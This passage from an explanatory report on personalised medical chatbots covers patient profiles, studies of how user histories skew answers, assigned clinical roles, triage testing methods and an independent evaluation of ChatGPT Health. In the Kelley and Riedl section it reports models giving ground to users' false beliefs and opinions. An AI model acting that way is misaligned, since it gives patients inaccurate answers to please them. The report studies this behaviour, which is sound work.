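In the Brazilian experiment, the general model did better with guideline passages in its input than any retrained model did without them. A patient profile is also part of the input, so the developer can correct a wrong fact by editing one line. The profile affects only that patient's answers, whereas retraining can change the answers other patients get. The risk is to that patient, because a fact in her profile can influence the answer to any question she asks, even an unrelated one.

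### From a stored fact to an answer

Before a fact can influence an answer, the chatbot's software must store it, select it for the question and write it into the input. The model then processes the fact together with the question, and each of these steps can go wrong.

The software may build a patient's profile from a form she fills in, her medical record, or facts that a language model saves from her finished chats, such as "takes 24 units of insulin at bedtime". Saving facts from chats can easily put someone else's details in her profile. For example, if a mother asks about her son's asthma, the software might record "has asthma" as a fact about her. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, analysed conversations donated by 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Of the 15,555 conversations about health, only 46% to 64%, depending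 on the country, concerned the user's own health. Some of the others were general questions, but women in Nigeria asked about a dependant in 11% of their health conversations.

A saved fact can also go out of date. Type 1 diabetes is permanent, but an insulin dose may change within weeks. If a fact changes at random at an average rate *λ*, the chance that it is still true after time *t* is *e*^(−*λt*). If a dose changes every three months on average, the saved dose has a 72% chance of still being current after one month and 37% after three. Software that stores a date with each fact can prompt for an update when the fact gets old.

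Software that selects facts from a connected record works much like retrieval and can miss the ones that matter. A question about morning blood sugar has little in common with an entry about a positive pregnancy test, so the software may leave that entry out. If the right advice depends on three facts and the software finds each one 90% of the time, with independent misses, all three reach the model only 73% of the time.

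The software then writes the selected facts into the input, usually above the question. It may add an instruction, such as "answer from this history" or "use these facts only if they matter", which can affect the answer as much as the facts do.

The model weighs the facts through a calculation called attention. For each new word, a layer gives every earlier piece of text *j* a score *sⱼ* and converts the scores into weights,

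*aⱼ* = *e*^(*sⱼ*) / Σ *e*^(*sₖ*)

where the sum runs over all the earlier pieces. It then combines information from all of them in proportion to these weights. A weight can be tiny but never exactly zero, so the patient's job contributes slightly even to an answer about insulin. The scores come from the model's training, and nobody at the clinic sets them.

A model can therefore receive a decisive fact about the user and still give it too little weight. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) reports tests of 16 models with the user's profile in the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Their scores for user-specific safety ranged from 4.1% to 32.2%. GPT-4o mini scored lowest on safety and highest on helpfulness (94.6%). These models are old, and newer ones may well do better.

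### One question with three profiles

Suppose the woman from the insulin clinic is now 24 weeks pregnant, and her diabetes team has raised her dose from 24 units to 40. She sends the same message about a week of morning readings at 180. The answers below are invented, but each would be a reasonable response to its input.

| Profile in the input | Answer | Effect on her |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Which type of diabetes do you have, what dose do you take, and could you be pregnant?" | She supplies the missing facts |
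| Correct: type 2 diabetes, 24 weeks pregnant, 40 units at bedtime | "That is well above the usual pregnancy limit of 95. Phone your diabetes or maternity team today." | She gets the right advice |
| Stale: type 2 diabetes, 24 units at bedtime, may adjust her own dose | "Take 26 units tonight, then add two more every three days until your reading is below 130." | She cuts her dose by 14 units and aims for the wrong target |

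The outdated profile is worse than no profile here. Its facts were all once true, and together they seem to answer the questions a careful chatbot would otherwise have asked. A chatbot without a profile might also have skipped those questions and given the standard schedule, but it could not have relied on an old dose.

The rule for placing patients in subgroups also applies to old facts. If using an outdated dose does three times as much harm as using a correct one does good, the chatbot should use a stored dose without checking only while the chance that it is outdated is below 25%. For a dose that changes every three months on average, that chance reaches 25% after about 26 days. The chatbot could then ask, "I have your dose as 24 units and no record of a pregnancy. Is that still right?"

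### How much a profile can improve safety

In *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (2025), Wu, Sun and colleagues used a benchmark called PENGUIN to measure the benefit of a user profile. Its 14,000 scenarios cover seven areas of life, including health. Each pairs a question with facts about the person asking, such as age, income, illnesses, history of self-harm and current mood. A sympathetic but general reply may comfort one person but endanger a suicidal person who asks the same question.

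Half of the scenarios came from Reddit posts and half were synthetic. Six models answered each question with and without the profile. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 on risk handling, empathy and fit to the person, and the safety score was the average of the three. Profiles raised this score from 2.8 to 4.0, a gain of 43.2%, and every model improved.

GPT-4o had the full profile even when it scored answers written without it. This is reasonable, because a patient's circumstances affect her whether or not the chatbot has them. But fit to the person makes up a third of the score, and a model without the profile can hardly do well on it. All three scores probably improved, but the average does not show how much of the gain was in handling risk. Fit alone could in principle account for the whole gain, because the three scores rose by 3.6 points in total and a single score can rise by 4.

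The scoring seems fairly reliable, since GPT-4o's scores agreed well with human raters' on 350 cases (kappa 0.688). However, GPT-4o was also one of the six models tested, and it wrote the synthetic questions. The Reddit half is unusual too, because Wu and colleagues kept only people who had revealed at least seven of the ten facts, 0.4% of those they considered.

Most patients reveal much less, so a chatbot has to ask. Wu and colleagues built a system that searches in advance for the most useful order in which to request facts, since some facts improve safety much more than others. When a user sends a question, the system looks up a suitable order and asks for one fact at a time until a separate component determines that there is enough information to answer. The system asked 2.7 questions on average and, according to the project page, raised safety scores by 31.6%. A few well-chosen questions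 may bring much of the benefit of a full profile without the risk that the facts are out of date.

Other research measures how often general advice is wrong for the person who received it. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) gives two examples of advice that scored 5 out of 7 for safety when rated without considering who was asking, but only 2 or 3 when rated for a particular vulnerable user.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found the same pattern in real conversations. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate ChatGPT's answers on a seven-point scale, first from the conversation alone and then with a list of facts the user had revealed in earlier conversations. A conversation counted as high-risk if any answer scored 3 or lower. From the conversation alone, 21% to 26% of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. Adding the facts raised that share by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four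 conversations that had looked safe were now rated high-risk. Ratings changed most for fitness advice, which had looked among the safest, because heavy lifting is risky for some people who have had surgery and fasting is risky for someone with an eating disorder.

These ratings show a need for profiles but not that profiles meet it, because the answers stayed the same. The size of the need is also uncertain. The list kept everything it had gathered from a user's earlier conversations, so a back problem from 2023 could lower the rating of exercise advice in 2026 even if it had healed. The rater was a language model, and no clinicians checked which answers were dangerous.

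### Factual errors that follow the user's history

Past chats can also make a model worse at questions whose answers are the same for everyone. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, built a test from 500 long chat histories. Each history came with one personal question that the model could answer only from the history, and one factual question whose answer did not depend on the user. They chose factual questions close to topics in the user's chats because they expected these to cause the most errors.

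The researchers tested three models with 7 to 14 billion weights and supplied the histories in four ways, such as retrieving old chats or summarising them into a profile. Factual accuracy ranged from 8.8% to 40.4% across the 12 combinations. When they retrieved old chats, using more of the history lowered accuracy further.

The paper's main results do not include results for the same models without a history. The closest substitute is a correction that removes the history's effect when a detector predicts a problem. With that correction, accuracy was 75% to 86% in 11 of the 12 combinations, so the models could apparently answer most of these questions.

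But the input included an instruction to answer from the chat history or the summary, which did not contain the answer. The grader would have marked a reply such as "your chats don't mention this" wrong, even though it followed the instruction. The low scores therefore probably include some harmless failures as well as false statements.

Sun and colleagues explain the errors by what happens inside the model. Let *h*(*x*) be the list of numbers that represents question *x* at some layer, and *h*(*x*, *u*) the list when the input also contains the user's history *u*. The history shifts the representation by

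*vᵤ* = *h*(*x*, *u*) − *h*(*x*)

If *f* is the direction in which the model represents the relevant fact, the shift changes the factual part by *vᵤ* · *f*. This is zero only if *vᵤ* and *f* are at right angles. Sun and colleagues argue that they usually are not, so the personal information partly overwrites the factual information. They call this entanglement.

As evidence, they report that adding the history changed the representations more for wrong answers than for right ones. This is weak support, because a wrong answer contains different words from the right one, so its representation would differ whatever the cause. They also found that the history reduced the probability of the correct answer mainly in the later layers, which shows where the error arises but not that entanglement causes it.

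Their correction starts by finding the layer where the history most affects the probability of the correct answer. A small classifier then uses the numbers in that layer to estimate the risk that the history is distorting a factual answer. If the risk is high, the program subtracts *vᵤ*. If the risk is low, it only pushes the representation slightly towards the typical pattern for either factual or personal questions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved chats.

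| Method | Factual questions correct | Personal questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| History, no correction | 8.8% | 35.6% |
| Subtracting the shift at high risk | 80.8% | 25.6% |
| Slight push only | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Both combined | 80.4% | 34.8% |

The slight push helped less in the other 11 combinations, raising factual accuracy by less than six points. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from detecting when to ignore the history. Developers might get a similar result by leaving the history out of the input for questions where it should be ignored. This would also work for commercial models whose internal numbers they cannot access.

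The correction would be hard to use in a medical chatbot because the test's questions are either factual or personal, and most medical questions are both. For example, the right blood sugar target is a medical fact, but it depends on whether the patient is pregnant. If the program subtracted the profile's effect to protect the fact, it would also remove the effect of knowing that the patient is pregnant, and could give the wrong target.

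Sun and colleagues also simulated what happens when people learn from a personalised model. Small language models played pupils and larger ones played teachers. Pupils taught by personalised teachers gave correct answers 10.5% less often on average. However, the ordinary teachers had instructions to explain in detail, step by step, while the personalised ones had to answer concisely from the chat history. The personalised teachers' worse instructions could account for much of the difference.

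### Judging emotions with a memory of the user

User profiles can change a model's judgement even when the question is about someone other than the user. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard test of understanding emotions. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model has to choose what he most likely feels. The correct answer is joy, but a model given a user profile may choose pride or relief.

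The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 user profiles, one describing a person with money and good connections and the other a person with financial and social difficulties. They removed nine of the test's 42 questions because human reviewers thought the right answer might depend on a person's background. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
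|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |

Profiles significantly changed the scores of 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. For some models, having any profile at all mattered more than the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users, which Fang and colleagues emphasise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell by almost 11 points with an advantaged user's profile, and by less than three further points with a disadvantaged user's. The test had only 33 questions, so each answer was worth about three points and the smaller differences may not hold on another test.

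If a daughter who works two jobs asks about her retired father's mood, her stress may also affect how the chatbot interprets his symptoms. Some models printed their reasoning before answering, and in it Fang and colleagues saw them apply facts about the user to the person in the question.

They tried to correct this by further training two small models on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was correct and stated that the user's profile did not matter. After 500 examples, Gemma 2 2B's score on the emotion test rose from 53.3% to 63.7%, but its score for following instructions fell from 59.5% to 55.4%. The other model showed the same pattern with smaller changes. Some loss elsewhere is unsurprising after fine-tuning. A medical chatbot trained this way might also learn to ignore a patient's pregnancy, since every example rewards it for ignoring the profile.

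### Why another study found little effect on facts

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, reached a more reassuring result on factual questions. They compared nine models' answers with and without profiles of invented users, which included details such as age, education, income and personality. A language model judged which answer in each pair was more emotionally validating, meaning it acknowledged the user's feelings more. If profiles had no effect, the judge would choose the answer given with the profile half the time.

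When giving personal advice, models with a user profile were warmer but more willing to challenge the user's view of the problem. The judge chose their answers as the warmer ones 65.8% of the time, and as the more accepting of the user's view only 26.8% of the time. In debates, however, models with a profile gave more ground to the user's opinion. A passage about Washington, DC, of similar length to a profile had no such effect, so the extra text alone was not the cause.

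The factual test used 999 multiple-choice questions on law and philosophy, in which the user claimed to strongly believe a wrong answer. Without a profile, this claim reduced accuracy by 14 percentage points in philosophy and 15 in law. With a profile, it reduced accuracy by 15 and 16 points. Most models agreed with the false claim about equally often with or without a profile, but Mistral Small agreed less often in law when it had one (57.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% without).

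Several differences between the tasks could explain why Sun and colleagues found large errors and Kelley and Riedl did not:

- The chat histories covered the same topics as the factual questions. The invented users' personalities had nothing to do with law or philosophy.
- Sun's input told the model to answer from the history. Kelley and Riedl gave no instruction about how to use the profile.
- Sun's models wrote free answers, so they could borrow a name or date from the history. The models in the other study had to pick a letter from a list.
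- The false claim was present both with and without the profile in Kelley and Riedl's comparison. They did not test a profile without a false claim, so their result shows only that profiles add little to the harm the claim already does.

Model size could also matter, because most of Kelley and Riedl's models were larger. But both studies included Llama 3.1 8B, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Rerunning Sun's questions without the instruction, and with histories on unrelated topics, would show how much each difference contributes.

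The multiple-choice format alone does not prevent a profile from changing a model's answers, since the emotion test was also multiple choice. A more likely explanation for the three results is that a profile changes an answer when it seems relevant to the question. A user's money troubles seem relevant to how people feel about a promotion, but her personality does not seem relevant to contract law. If this is right, medical chatbots are especially prone to the effect, because nearly everything in a patient's record seems relevant to a question about her health. None of these studies tested this by pairing medical records with medical questions.

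Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round arguments in which one instance of a model defended a position and another attacked it. Giving the defender a profile of its opponent did not make it abandon its position significantly more often, but it gave way more often when the opponent argued from personal experience. So a chatbot may find it harder to resist a patient who insists that doubling her dose has always worked for her than one who only states a false belief. The experiment used a single model for both sides and had no human participants.

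### Telling the model to be a doctor

Developers can also assign a role to the chatbot itself. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assigned medical role improves triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. Five medical models chose whether a patient should stay at home, get routine care or get emergency care. The instructions told the models to act as an emergency physician, an emergency nurse or a helpful assistant, or gave them no role.

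The emergency cases were 1,466 hospital patients with a suspected stroke or a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain. Medical roles raised accuracy on these cases by about 20 percentage points and improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, by a similar amount. In 201 routine cases, the same roles reduced accuracy by about 10 points. This loss was about half the size of the gain, although the paper's abstract describes the two as "comparable margins".

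Medical roles made the models choose emergency care more often, by up to 21 percentage points, and this shift may explain both results even if the roles added no medical skill. Suppose a role moves 20 of every 100 patients from routine to emergency care. If 18 of them have an emergency, 18 answers become right and two become wrong, so accuracy rises by 16 points. If only five do, accuracy falls by 10 points.

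Accuracy also gives equal weight to both kinds of error. Sending a patient with a cold to hospital wastes her time and a bed, but advising less urgent care than a patient needs (under-triage) can leave a stroke untreated. A clinic might reasonably accept some unnecessary visits to avoid missing strokes.

Abdullahi and colleagues tested only emergency roles, so their study doesn't show whether a family doctor's role would have helped with the routine cases. Their result is evidence that a role suited to one setting can cause harm in another, which fits the trade-off claim.

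Describing the physician as bold or cautious did not reliably control the models' caution. One model chose emergency care for 72% of patients in the cautious role and 69% in the bold one. Another chose it for 85% in the cautious role and 87% in the bold one.

Three clinicians, who also co-wrote the paper, compared pairs of answers, one written in a medical role and one without. On questions about patient safety, they preferred the medical role in 77.5% of the judgements they made with at least moderate confidence. Their agreement with each other was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.43 based on only 16 responses. They had low confidence in 95.9% of their judgements about the quality of reasoning in the triage answers, so the researchers could not calculate agreement for those. Each task used 50 pairs on which three language models had agreed unanimously, so agreement on ordinary answers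 could be lower.

Assigned roles may matter less when the task is to explain a condition. In *Comparative Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Orthodontic Patient Communication*, Allaf, Özcan and Ögüt Özuğur (2026) had five recent models explain three dental problems in Turkish, answering as an orthodontist, a general dentist or an experienced patient. Three orthodontists scored the 135 explanations without being told the role, and the scores were almost the same across roles.

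The description of the reader affected the scores. Explanations for an engineer averaged 2.85 out of 5, compared with 3.28 for an adult without technical education and 3.22 for a healthcare worker. The scores depend somewhat on who was judging, because Allaf and colleagues replaced one orthodontist whose ratings were unrelated to the others'. The engineer's explanations still scored lowest with the original ratings included. An engineer with a crossbite needs the same treatment as anyone else with one, so a clinic that stores patients' occupations should check whether its chatbot explains things worse to some of them.

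## Testing a tailored chatbot across wording, patients and settings

A clinic can test whether its chatbot gives engineers worse explanations by changing the occupation in a patient profile and comparing the answers. It can test misspelt messages, pregnant patients and foreign measurement units the same way. To also check the claimed trade-off between tailoring and robustness, the clinic has to give every version of every case to both the tailored model and the general one.

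### Two models, the same cases

Suppose the insulin clinic collects 300 questions from the patients it built the assistant for and 300 from other people. Both models answer all 600, and clinicians grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. *T* and *G* are the shares of acceptable answers from the tailored and general models. If the trade-off claim is right, *T* − *G* will be positive for the intended patients and negative for the other people.

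The clinic then alters each case in one respect at a time:

| What changes | Example | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "sugar 180 evry morning wat do i do w insulin" | Gives the same advice |
| An irrelevant attribute | The patient is an engineer instead of a teacher | Gives the same advice |
| A relevant attribute | The patient is 24 weeks pregnant | Drops the dosing schedule and sends her to her diabetes or maternity team |
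| Setting | A British clinic's patient reports a reading of 10 | Treats it as 180 in American units |

Changing one thing at a time shows what caused a different answer. If a pregnant woman's misspelt message in British units gets a bad reply, the cause could be the pregnancy, the spelling or the units. But some failures appear only when changes are combined, so the clinic should also test a few combinations.

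To find out whether tailoring made the chatbot more sensitive to a change, the clinic compares the two models' losses:

(*T* altered − *T* original) − (*G* altered − *G* original)

If misspellings cut the tailored model's score from 90% to 80% and the general model's from 80% to 70%, the difference between the two changes is zero, and tailoring has not made the problem worse. If the general model stays at 80%, the difference is −10 points, which suggests that tailoring made the model more sensitive to misspellings.

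The right baseline depends on the method. A fine-tuned model should be compared with the original model given the same instructions, and a model given a profile should be compared with the same model without one. Kelley and Riedl added unrelated text as long as the profile, which checks whether length alone matters. A product that combines several methods should be tested with each one switched off in turn.

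A chatbot's answers also vary from one run to the next. If a chatbot recommends emergency care 90% of the time for a case, two answers to the same message will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A tester who asks each version once could mistake this for an effect of wording. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* reports a test of GPT-4 that avoids this mistake. The researchers ran each combination of 391 simulated patients and nine prompts ten times, which gave 35,190 answers and let them separate the variation between repeats from the variation between prompts. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the same method can be used to test newer models.

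### Average, worst group and severity

A single score can hide the errors that matter most. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three chatbots each gave 150 answers to questions about breathing problems:

| Chatbot | Under-triage, all cases | Under-triage, high-risk cases | Severe under-triage, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
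| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8.0% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16.0% | 3.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22.0% | 5.3% |

All three chatbots did worse on the high-risk cases, where a mistake does more harm. There were only 50 of these cases, so ChatGPT-5.5's 8% error rate is based on four errors, and the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 19%.

A clinic needs to count a chatbot's missed emergencies separately because an average error can hide them. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) rates urgency from 1 to 4, with emergencies at 4, and subtracts the correct level from the chatbot's. If a chatbot puts one emergency at level 2 and one level-2 case at level 4, the errors are −2 and +2, which average to zero. The average absolute error is 2, but like accuracy it gives equal weight to underestimates and overestimates of urgency.

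A chatbot can triage well and still give poor help. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT's recommended urgency was acceptable in 80% of 90 answers, but only 12 of the 30 answers that called for a crisis response gave a complete one. The test covered only one narrow patient group, so it could not detect a trade-off between performance in that group and performance in others.

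The clinic also has to define what counts as an error before it sees the answers. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, and the lowest may partly reflect a stricter definition based on harm. If graders applied one definition to the tailored model and another to the general model, the clinic couldn't tell whether a difference in error rates came from the models or the definitions.

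A chatbot's stated confidence is little help in finding its errors. In the psychiatric test, 95.6% of the confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies the chatbots under-triaged.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose a chatbot makes no dangerous errors in 39 cases, the average number in each of the 256 cells made by eight yes/no attributes. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

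(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This shortcut, known as the rule of three, gives 7.7% for 39 cases, while the exact answer is 7.4%. A chatbot could therefore score perfectly in one cell and still make a dangerous error for one patient in 14.

The clinic needs about 300 cases without a failure in each cell to bound that cell's failure rate at 1%. Testing 256 cells therefore takes 76,800 cases, and testing two models means grading 153,600 answers. If one case in a cell fails, that cell needs 473 cases instead.

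Even an excellent chatbot would have trouble passing. With a true failure rate of 0.1% in every cell, it would fail at least once in about 66 cells, or 26% of them. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% in every cell would show no failures in about 13 cells by luck.

Sharing information between cells can greatly reduce the number of cases the clinic needs. Suppose it writes 1,200 cases, four or five for each of the 256 cells. Each attribute appears in half of the cases, so the clinic can compare 600 pregnant patients with 600 others. Each pair of attributes, such as pregnancy and kidney disease, appears in a quarter. If the chatbot makes no errors in those 300 cases, its average failure rate for that pair is probably below 1%.

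But that is an average over 64 cells. If the chatbot fails only when a pregnant patient with kidney disease also writes in Spanish and takes steroids, the 300 cases include about 75 such patients. If it fails only for one combination of all eight attributes, there are only four or five. If the chatbot fails in 20% of such cases, a sample of five would show no failure about a third of the time.

A statistical model can estimate the cell from similar cells, but it cannot recover information missing from those five cases, and the estimate works only if the attributes combine in a regular way. The clinic should therefore pool data across cells to estimate the effect of each attribute, and use its extra cases to test combinations that clinicians consider dangerous.

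Rewording a case 16 times does not make 16 cases either. If *n* answers come in sets of *m* about the same patient, and answers within a set have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases. When *ρ* is 1, only the number of patients counts.

### Misspellings, extra spaces and a change of sex

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested changes to messages that should not affect a patient's care. They used 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, after removing those in which the patient's sex could matter medically. They altered each message in nine ways: swapping or removing the patient's sex; making the language more uncertain or more dramatic; adding exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces; and putting the text entirely in capitals or in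 lower case.

Four models then advised whether the patient should manage the problem at home, come in for a visit or receive other clinical resources. Across the nine changes, advice about managing at home changed about 7% to 9% more often than for the original messages.

That figure counts changes in either direction, so it does not represent a rise in advice to stay at home. Gourabathina and colleagues measured changes towards less care separately. On the question of managing at home, such changes rose by 5.2 percentage points when the sex was swapped, 3.6 with extra spaces and 6.5 with dramatic language. They rose by only 1 point with typing errors, which could be chance.

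Dramatic language had the largest effect overall, changing 12.9% more of the advice about managing at home. But a language model rewrote those messages and made them 10% to 15% longer, so it may have altered some medical details. Extra spaces are a cleaner test because a simple program inserts them without changing the words, and they still changed 6.4% more of the advice.

With extra spaces in the message, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Swapping the stated sex changed the advice as well, although the researchers had kept only cases in which sex should make no difference. Swapping an irrelevant attribute in this way shows whether it affects the chatbot's advice. The clinic also has to swap relevant facts, such as pregnancy, and check that the advice does change.

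The four models were GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, which is tailored to medicine. All are old, and current models may handle stray spaces better. The main results average Palmyra-Med with the other three and do not compare it with a version without medical training, so they cannot show whether that training made it more or less sensitive to wording.

### The ChatGPT Health test

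In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) independently tested ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January 2026, days after its launch. They wrote 60 vignettes from 30 medical scenarios. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added measurements such as blood results.

They ran each vignette in 16 variants, covering every combination of two races, two sexes, a remark by someone else or none, and an obstacle to care (such as lack of transport) or none. That produced 960 responses. Three physicians had decided the right level of urgency for each vignette. The table shows the results for the half of the vignettes where they accepted only one level.

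| Correct advice | Responses | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 51.6% | – |
| All | 480 | 9.0% | 24.8% |

The overall under-triage rate of 9% obscures the fact that ChatGPT Health missed more than half of the emergencies. Some accounts, including TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, give the failure rate for emergencies as 48%, but this is the share it got right. The study's abstract lists that figure in a sentence about failures.

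The 64 emergency responses came from only two scenarios. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis in a young man with type 1 diabetes in 5 of 32. The variation in rates between the four emergency vignettes gives a *ρ* of about 0.6, so the 64 responses carry roughly as much information as six independent cases. The margin of error on the 52% under-triage rate is therefore about 40 percentage points either way.

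A reviewer made a similar objection in the journal's *Peer Review File*, noting that 960 responses are not 960 separate tests if the variants hardly affect the answers. In reply to concerns about the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses to these new scenarios, though the team ran them later, on 27 January, possibly on a different version of the product. Across all six scenarios, it missed 17% of emergencies. The 52% is therefore good evidence of a dangerous weakness in two conditions, but it doesn't show how often the product misses emergencies in general.

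**Remarks by other people.** Some variants included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In vignettes with two acceptable levels of urgency, ChatGPT Health's advice differed from its answer to the plain version in 13.3% of responses with a remark and 3.3% of those without. From these percentages alone, the odds of a different answer (the chance that it differed divided by the chance that it didn't) were 4.5 times as high with a remark. A statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes gave an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

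The abstract describes these remarks as minimising the symptoms, but some of them raised a false alarm instead. Of the 40 changes in advice, with and without remarks, 21 were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 changes after a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. Remarks also had no significant effect on under-triage in the cases with one right answer. The test shows that irrelevant opinions can change a borderline decision, but it doesn't show that a friend's reassurance makes ChatGPT Health miss an emergency.

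Neither race nor sex had a significant effect, but the test was too small to rule one out. ChatGPT Health under-triaged urgent and emergency cases in 17.0% of responses for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients. The data are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients. In the ketoacidosis vignette with blood results, it under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about 28% of the time.

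According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the prompts also stated a patient's race only if the patient was Black, so the test compared mentioning a race with mentioning none. Stating every patient's race would have given a fairer comparison.

The researchers typed every fact into the message, started a new conversation each time, and instructed ChatGPT Health to answer only from the information in the message. Neither the article nor its supplement mentions connecting any records. The test therefore provides little evidence about the effect of connected records, the feature that tailors the product to a patient. To measure that effect, researchers would have to run the same cases with and without connected records.

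The two versions of each scenario are a partial substitute, since one contains more facts about the same patient. Adding measurements raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mostly because ChatGPT Health recommended fewer unnecessary visits. For example, it no longer sent a man with a mild sore throat to a doctor when the message included a negative throat swab. But all five errors on ketoacidosis occurred when the message included the blood results. In those cases, ChatGPT Health named the condition, called the patient's stable values reassuring, and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

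Extra facts also affected a safety feature, a banner with a crisis line number. In one scenario, a man said he had thought of a way to kill himself. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when he gave only his symptoms, but in none when the message also included normal blood tests, which have no bearing on his risk. In another scenario, the effect was reversed, and the banner appeared in all 16 responses with test results and in 7 of 16 without them. A product that automatically adds a patient's records to the input could cause the same problem.

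### The same emergencies in another format

OpenAI objected that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which users add details in reply to follow-up questions, according to DHInsights. But the test's prompt required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that patients describe their symptoms less clearly than the vignettes do, so performance with real patients is unlikely to be better.

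In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format mattered. They could not use ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they ran six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They took the plain variant of each of the 60 vignettes and asked a language model to rewrite it as a patient might, without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or urgency.

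| Message | Form of the answer | Accuracy, 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style message | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style message | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Allowing free answers made the models look worse on emergencies. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted all the free answers into letters on the triage scale. Every answer they scored as under-triage had told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no option between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so they scored those answers as the less urgent option. The free answers also often included conditional advice, with 60% telling the patient to seek more urgent care depending on something the patient should check or report.

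The 50% figure therefore probably overstates the danger. A physician on the team rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe. But some of these errors could still be harmful, because "today" may be too late for someone whose asthma is getting worse despite an inhaler.

In an earlier experiment, the same team used its own scenarios and found that the format had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the count rose from 0 to 25, while two Claude models gave the right advice every time in both formats. Requiring a letter can therefore hide good advice in one case and raise the score in another.

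The retest does not show that ChatGPT Health triages emergencies reliably. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that the product missed only one of the four emergencies on the plain variants, and they treat this 25% as the proper comparison for their own results. But one of the three correct answers, for the asthma patient who gave only symptoms, was probably luck, because the product under-triaged that patient in all 15 other variants.

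In these results, fine-tuning often made models worse at following instructions. When a clinic compares a tailored model with a general one, the tailored model might therefore score badly on a test that requires a single-letter answer, even if its medical advice is unchanged. The clinic should test both models in at least two formats, count unusable answers separately, and have clinicians read a sample of the free-text answers.

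### Real and simulated patients

A vignette gives the chatbot all the facts at once, whereas many patients reveal them gradually or not at all. Testing how the chatbot handles such patients requires conversations, but real ones are hard to obtain. *TriageSim* (2026) attributes the shortage of emergency triage recordings to privacy rules and other regulation. Developers therefore often use a second language model to play the patient.

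*The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence* (Matos, Buege and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot. The patients differed widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion, whereas the simulated patients that developers rely on are often cooperative and articulate. A chatbot that works well with simulated patients may do worse with someone who is frightened, gives one-word answers or changes the subject.

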